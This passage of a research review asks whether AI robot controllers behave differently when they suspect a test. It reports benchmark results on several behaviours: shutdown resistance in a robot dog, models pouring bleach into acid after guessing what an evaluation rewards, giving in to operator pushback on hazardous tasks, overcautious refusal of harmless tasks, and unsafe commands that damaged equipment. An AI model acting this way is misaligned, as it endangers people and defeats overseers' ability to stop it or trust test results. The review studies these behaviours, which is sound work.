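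The bandit result is the better warning for robotics because the model had already worked out which button to press. Likewise, if a robot's model correctly wrote that it was being evaluated, this would not show that the robot's next action took the evaluation into account.

### Why AUROC and a detection rate are not directly comparable

A clinical study from 2026 seems to show an even wider gap. The internal states of a language model separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, while the model's output detected only 45.1% of the hazards. These two numbers measure different things, so subtracting one from the other does not show that about 53 points of knowledge went unused.

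AUROC measures how well scores rank hazardous cases above harmless ones, while a detection rate also depends on the threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose four hazardous cases have scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and four harmless ones have 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Every hazardous case ranks above every harmless one, so the AUROC is 100%. With these same scores, a system that raises an alarm only above 0.7 detects one hazard in four, and one that raises an alarm above 0.35 detects all four.

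A fair comparison needs the rate of false alarms. Let f be the share of harmless cases that cause an alarm and d the share of hazards detected at that setting. Since d can only rise as f rises,

AUROC ≤ 1 − f(1 − d)

With an AUROC of 98.2% and false alarms in 10% of harmless cases, the internal scores must detect at least 82% of hazards. They are certain to detect at least 45.1% only if the false-alarm rate is about 3.3% or higher. If the model's output raised false alarms at least that often, the internal states held usable information that the output missed. If it raised fewer, the AUROC and the detection rate alone can't establish this. Even in the first case, a probe has been trained on labelled cases to find that information, and the model's own output stage may never have had such training.

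### What would differ in a VLA

In the text experiments, the description and the behaviour are both text, drawn from the same output vocabulary. Training on the sentence about Pangolin changes the same network that writes the answer. GPT-3 had to connect the name with a skill it already had, writing German.

An action expert has its own weights, output and training data. Suppose a developer trained a VLA's backbone on thousands of documents stating that the robot lifts its hand 5 cm higher during tests. The backbone might learn to repeat the statement and even to recognise a test. But the documents contain no movements, so they wouldn't teach the expert to lift the hand when the backbone's internal states changed. They could still affect the movement indirectly if recognising a test put the backbone into a state similar to the one produced by an instruction to lift something high, because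 the expert would already have a suitable response to that state. Steering can similarly bring out a movement that a policy has already learned.

The results of Meinke and Evans suggest that demonstrations would usually outweigh such a description. If the recorded arm moves at the same height in every test, the examples strongly favour that height, and a description that roughly doubles the odds of another height would rarely change how the robot moves. It might do so where demonstrators had used both heights about equally often.

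How far the text results apply to a robot policy should depend on how the policy produces its actions. RT-2 uses one vocabulary for words and movements, but in one version the tokens used for actions were rare in text. VLM2VLA writes displacements as ordinary numbers, so a sentence about moving 5 cm higher shares some tokens with the movement itself. Of these policies, it most closely matches the chatbot experiments, though nobody seems to have trained it on descriptions of its own behaviour.

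In π0.5, a learned description could also affect movement through the written subtask. It could change that text from "pick up the plate" to "wait", for instance, in the same way that it changed GPT-3's answers. The action expert would then only have to follow the instruction, which it could do if its demonstrations had taught it what to do when told to wait. Language-model controllers are even more similar to the models in these experiments because all their output is text.

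## SayDo: robot controllers that suspect a test and what they then do

Language-model controllers often reason in writing, so researchers can check whether a controller suspects a test and compare this with what the robot does next. Benjamin Alt made this comparison in *SayDo*, a benchmark from November 2026 that is mainly meant to measure whether models that are safe in conversation stay safe when they control a robot.

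### Eleven tasks in six settings

Each of SayDo's eleven tasks pairs a harmless instruction with a danger in the scene. In the buffer task, an operator asks the robot to add the contents of one bottle to another, and the laboratory's records show that the bottles contain bleach and hydrochloric acid, which release chlorine when mixed. In the candle task, someone asks the robot to light a candle that is a few centimetres below a cotton curtain. The only safe response in these hazardous versions is to decline and tell a person.

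Alt gave the models every task in six settings:

1. The model reads a description of the scene and answers what an imagined robot should do.
2. It reads the same description, now addressed to it as the robot.
3. It sees a camera image in place of the description.
4. It reads a sensor log and writes a whole plan as a list of robot commands.
5. It issues one command at a time and reads a new sensor log after each.
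6. It issues one command at a time to a simulated Franka arm and sees new camera images after each.

The first four settings are single-turn and the last two are closed-loop. The model can find out about the danger in all six.

Six models ran each task ten times in each setting, for a total of 11,480 episodes including harmless control tasks and versions that offered a safe alternative. The models took the dangerous action in 14% of hazardous episodes in the first setting and 47% with the simulated arm. The whole increase came from the three open-weight models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, declined to light the candle in all 20 chat episodes but lit it in all ten with the simulated arm.

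| Model | Unsafe: imagined robot | Unsafe: simulated arm | Suspected a test: single-turn | Suspected a test: closed-loop | Hazardous episodes with visible reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 80% | 48% | 19% | 660 of 660 |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 80% | 16% | 7% | 660 of 660 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 90% | 12% | 1% | 660 of 660 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 104 of 640 |
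| GPT-6 Astra | 4% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 75 of 640 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 25% | 23% | 0% | 0% | 603 of 660 |

The models flagged the danger before acting in 73% of all unsafe episodes and in 55% of the closed-loop ones. The GPT models' low rates partly reflect general caution, since GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also left 20% and 28% of the harmless closed-loop tasks unfinished.

### How often the models suspected a test

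In early versions of the benchmark, models often suspected a test when the first task was hazardous. Alt therefore put one or two harmless tasks before each hazardous one and worded the instructions as a busy colleague or relative might. Another language model read the reasoning from each episode and recorded whether it suggested that the model suspected a test.

The models suspected a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of closed-loop episodes with visible reasoning. The rate fell in each of the three open-weight models, so the drop doesn't come from a different mix of models. Shorter reasoning doesn't explain the drop for DeepSeek, because it wrote more with the simulated arm than in any single-turn setting. But DeepSeek suspected a test in 29% of episodes with the simulated arm and only 9% of those with the text log, so controlling a robot doesn't reliably remove suspicion.

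The labels seem fairly stable. Alt had the reasoning labelled twice more, once with a prompt that also counted tentative suspicion and once with a different model as the judge. The three sets of labels agreed on 97 to 98% of episodes.

### Whether suspicion makes the robot safer

DeepSeek acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. Alt concludes that if suspicion caused this difference, a test would make the model look safer than it is in ordinary use. The comparison is only a correlation, because he did not control which episodes led the model to suspect a test.

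One alternative explanation is that DeepSeek suspected tests most often in the settings where it seldom acted unsafely anyway. Alt's counts allow a rough check. For each setting s, let n_s be the number of episodes with suspicion and u_s the unsafe rate across all episodes in that setting. If suspicion made no difference within a setting, the unsafe rate among episodes with suspicion would be about

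Σ n_s u_s / Σ n_s

For DeepSeek, the six values of n_s are 67, 47, 36, 63, 10 and 32, and the values of u_s are 2%, 1%, 21%, 49%, 48% and 80%. The formula gives about 28%. The same calculation for the episodes without suspicion gives 37%.

| Model | Observed: suspicion | Observed: no suspicion | Expected from settings: suspicion | Expected from settings: no suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 24% | 39% | 28% | 37% |
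| Kimi K3 | 25% | 38% | 29% | 37% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 63% | 56% | 63% |

The mix of settings would therefore account for all of the difference for Qwen and more than half of it for DeepSeek and Kimi K3, leaving about five points for each of those two. Differences between tasks could account for some of the remainder, but Alt's tables don't break suspicion down by task.

Recognising the hazard could also cause both the suspicion and the refusal. With the simulated arm, DeepSeek suspected a test in 29% of hazardous episodes but only 14% of harmless ones, so something about the hazardous scenes made suspicion more likely. A refusal could even come before the suspicion, because the operator objects when a model declines, and the model then writes more reasoning in which suspicion can appear.

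In one buffer episode, suspicion of a test led to the dangerous action. DeepSeek recognised that bleach and acid produce chlorine, called the environment a simulated evaluation, and considered that refusing might be correct. It then reasoned that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and poured. Recognising a test doesn't alone determine what a model does, because the model also has to guess what the test rewards.

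Missing reasoning also limits the comparison. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra returned reasoning in only 179 of their 1,280 hazardous episodes, and Alt had summaries for Claude Fable 5.2, which may have left out suspicion present in the full reasoning. Even complete reasoning can omit what a model has recognised, as happened in the tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Some episodes counted as having no suspicion may therefore have involved it, which would usually make a real effect look smaller.

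### When the operator objects to a refusal

SayDo also measures how a controller responds when a person intervenes. If the model declines a hazardous task, the operator gives up to three scripted replies, none of which adds information about the danger. The operator first reassures the model, then appeals to their own authority, and finally describes the problems that refusing would cause and repeats the request.

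The table shows how often a model that had first declined went on to take the dangerous action.

| Model | Chat and image | Plan | Closed-loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3% | 43% | 49% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 18% | 28% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 41% | 35% | 60% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 14% | 24% | 25% |

Claude Fable 5.2's unsafe behavior depended heavily on the operator, which its overall unsafe rate doesn't show. It acted on the original instruction in only 2 of 220 closed-loop episodes, but gave in to the operator in 54 more. The GPT models never gave in during 1,131 episodes.

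The replies clearly changed what the robot did, and the reasoning sometimes mentioned the operator's role. In the fridge task, DeepSeek found that a bottle contained a Salmonella culture and declined to put it in a fridge for reagents. After the first reply, it reasoned "Operator overrides" and put the bottle in. In one chat episode, it described the same step as an authorised deviation from procedure and proposed to log it. Here the reasoning refers to a fact about oversight, that the operator may overrule the robot, just before the action changes.

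It is less clear that the operator's authority caused the change. Most models that gave way did so at the reassurance, before the script appealed to authority. Assuming the operator continued in every remaining episode, roughly 11% of refusals ended at the first reply, 3% of the rest at the second and 1% of the rest at the third. The arguments always came in the same order, so these figures can't show which is most persuasive. The test also didn't include a bystander making the same remarks, so a model may simply follow the latest instruction.

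Giving way to the operator is the wrong response in SayDo, so a robot that always obeyed would do badly. With most corrections, though, people want a robot to give way. The pushback results therefore don't show how readily these models would accept an intervention that made them safer, such as an order to stop.

### A shutdown button and ambiguous instructions

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes tests of a language model controlling a robot dog on patrol. When the model saw a person press a shutdown button, it acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced this behaviour in simulation but did not eliminate it.

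Palisade had earlier reported similar behaviour in software, where a model had to solve several maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next one would shut it down. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that conflicting instructions explain the result. The user had asked the model to solve the problems and also to allow shutdown, without making clear which mattered more.

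Researchers at Google DeepMind rebuilt the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted any action other than asking for the next problem as non-compliance, even a harmless one such as submitting answers early. The model complied in 7% of episodes when the instructions didn't mention shutdown and in 84% when they included a directive to allow it. When the researchers added that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model complied in all 1,000 episodes. It still complied when told that a newer model would replace it. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the clarified instructions.

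*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials of the software experiment with thirteen models, and likewise finds that behaviour depends on how strong and clear the instruction is. The resistance that remained on the robot dog doesn't refute the explanation, since Google DeepMind found that Palisade's clarified instructions for the software experiment worked less well than its own, though Google DeepMind didn't test the robot.

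A reader of Google DeepMind's post objected that its focus on ambiguity misses the main concern. If a model prevents a shutdown because it can't finish its task otherwise, it has found a subgoal that would serve many other tasks too, and a clear instruction may outweigh that reasoning without removing it. A commenter replied that the findings are consistent with ordinary instruction following and give no evidence of a general wish to survive. Both sides can accept the numbers but disagree about whether preventing a shutdown to finish one task predicts similar behaviour more widely.

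In 33% of the episodes in which Gemini didn't comply, it considered in its reasoning whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. This rose to 89% in the smaller number of such episodes in which the instructions had told it to allow shutdown. A model that thinks the shutdown message is part of the challenge may try to get around it, so suspecting a test doesn't always make a model more obedient.

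### Direct control of the gripper and joints

SayDo's controllers issue skill calls such as "pick", "place" and "pour", and motion-planning software works out the path, whereas a VLA outputs the movements itself. In 398 of the 3,800 closed-loop episodes, software also finished putting an object down because the simulated arm could not do so reliably. Suspicion could change which call the model issued or make it stop, but the model had no control over how fast the arm moved or how high it lifted a bottle.

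Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave models more direct control. Their benchmark, RoboHarm, has five dangerous tasks for a two-armed robot, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. They asked seven models to write step-by-step instructions, then let the same models control the robot by specifying either its joint angles or the position and orientation of its gripper.

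In simulation, the models refused 73% of the text requests, 19% of the tasks with gripper control and 19% with joint control. Adding the list of objects from the text version to the gripper controller's prompt resulted in 18% refusal, so missing information about the objects doesn't explain the drop. On the physical robot, six models with gripper control refused 18% of 612 trials. Three of them also used joint control and refused 41% of 252 trials, compared with 31% in simulation.

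These results complicate SayDo's finding that only open-weight models became less safe. All seven models in RoboHarm are closed-weight, and every one refused less often once it controlled the robot. Both studies tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, but they differ in tasks, instructions and the kind of command the model writes, so it isn't possible to tell which difference matters.

The transcripts contain other cases where models didn't apply what they knew. In the 174 physical runs where a model went along with the burner task, the model never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models cited these dangers in text. Models also seem to judge the situation mainly at the start. Only 12 of 214 safety refusals came after the robot had begun the task, and in 11 of those the relevant clue was already visible in the first image. If models treat signs of a test in the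 same way, a clue that appears halfway through may have little effect.

Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, suggests that such gaps arise because the prompt in a robot's control loop asks only for the next motion, not whether the robot should proceed. The model in his study could recognise the hazard when a separate prompt asked about it. He tested one model on one robot, and he ran the separate check on recorded images from the start of each task, so its effect in a running control loop is unknown. Similarly, a controller might identify a test if asked, but not consider whether it is being tested while choosing its next movement.

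Sun and colleagues didn't measure evaluation awareness. They state that it would make models refuse more often, so their figures may overstate how often models refuse outside tests. That is plausible for an obvious safety test, but DeepSeek's reasoning in the buffer task suggests that awareness could make models refuse less.

### General models as robot policies

Control of this kind matters little unless general models can operate a robot, and most couldn't until recently. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three general models on the 42 simulated tasks in the RoboDojo benchmark. At each turn, the model sees three camera images and the robot's state, and writes a target position, orientation and gripper opening for one or both arms. Ordinary software then plans and executes a path to the target. The system uses no learned robot policy, and the researchers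 didn't train the models on robot data.

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.5% of trials on average. DM0.5, the best of 40 robot policies on the public leaderboard, reached 19.3%, and GPT-5.5 reached 0.9%. Astra was strongest where the robot had to understand language or images, with 31.0% on open-ended tasks against 2.1% for DM0.5. On precision tasks it succeeded in 4.0% of trials, against 16.8% for DM0.5. The comparison slightly favours the general models because their prompts included a description of each task and its scoring, which the other policies didn't receive.

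A fact that such a model infers can apparently change the targets it writes. Zhang and colleagues reversed the axes of the robot's coordinate system without telling Astra, though the permitted ranges in its prompt changed to match. Astra still succeeded in four of eight trials. In one of them, it wrote that it had forward and backward reversed, and its later commands changed. The researchers selected this example and can't tell which input led to the correction. But a numerical target is closer to a VLA's output than a call to "pick" is.

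The prompt also includes the fact that RoboDojo's reward judges the episode, and it lists how many points each stage earns. It describes the model as controlling a real robot, although these trials took place in simulation. Zhang and colleagues never repeated the trials with only the scoring information removed, so we can't tell from their results whether it changed any movement.

The researchers also tried Astra on physical robots, but stopped after it repeatedly issued unsafe commands, some of which damaged equipment. These trials are too selective to give a success rate. They had the impression that Astra was more reliable at interpreting the tasks than at carrying them out safely.

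Astra differs from a VLA even when it writes every target, because it still reasons and answers in text. Zhang and colleagues base the distinction on training, so a general model fine-tuned to turn robot observations into actions would count as a VLA.

### No direct test in a VLA

No published study appears to test whether a VLA moves differently because it recognises an evaluation. Nobody seems even to have used probes like those of Heidari and colleagues to check whether a VLA recognises a test.

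The closest work is about a more basic fact, whether anyone has asked the robot to do something. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) examines robots that start a task without an instruction, and four approaches to preventing this. It concludes that the policy in each of the four fails to represent whether it has been asked to do anything. It also cites an earlier finding that prompting VLAs to check whether an instruction makes sense produced no consistent, selective change in behaviour.

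In the study, a fine-tuned GR00T N1.7 given an empty instruction completed the designated task in 6.5% of trials. That success rate doesn't show whether the robot held still in the other trials, because a robot can move a great deal and still fail. A test of evaluation awareness that recorded only success would have the same problem.

Grant, Zhao and Wang's probes could detect empty prompts in all five VLAs they tested, so a policy that acts without an instruction may still encode that the instruction is missing.
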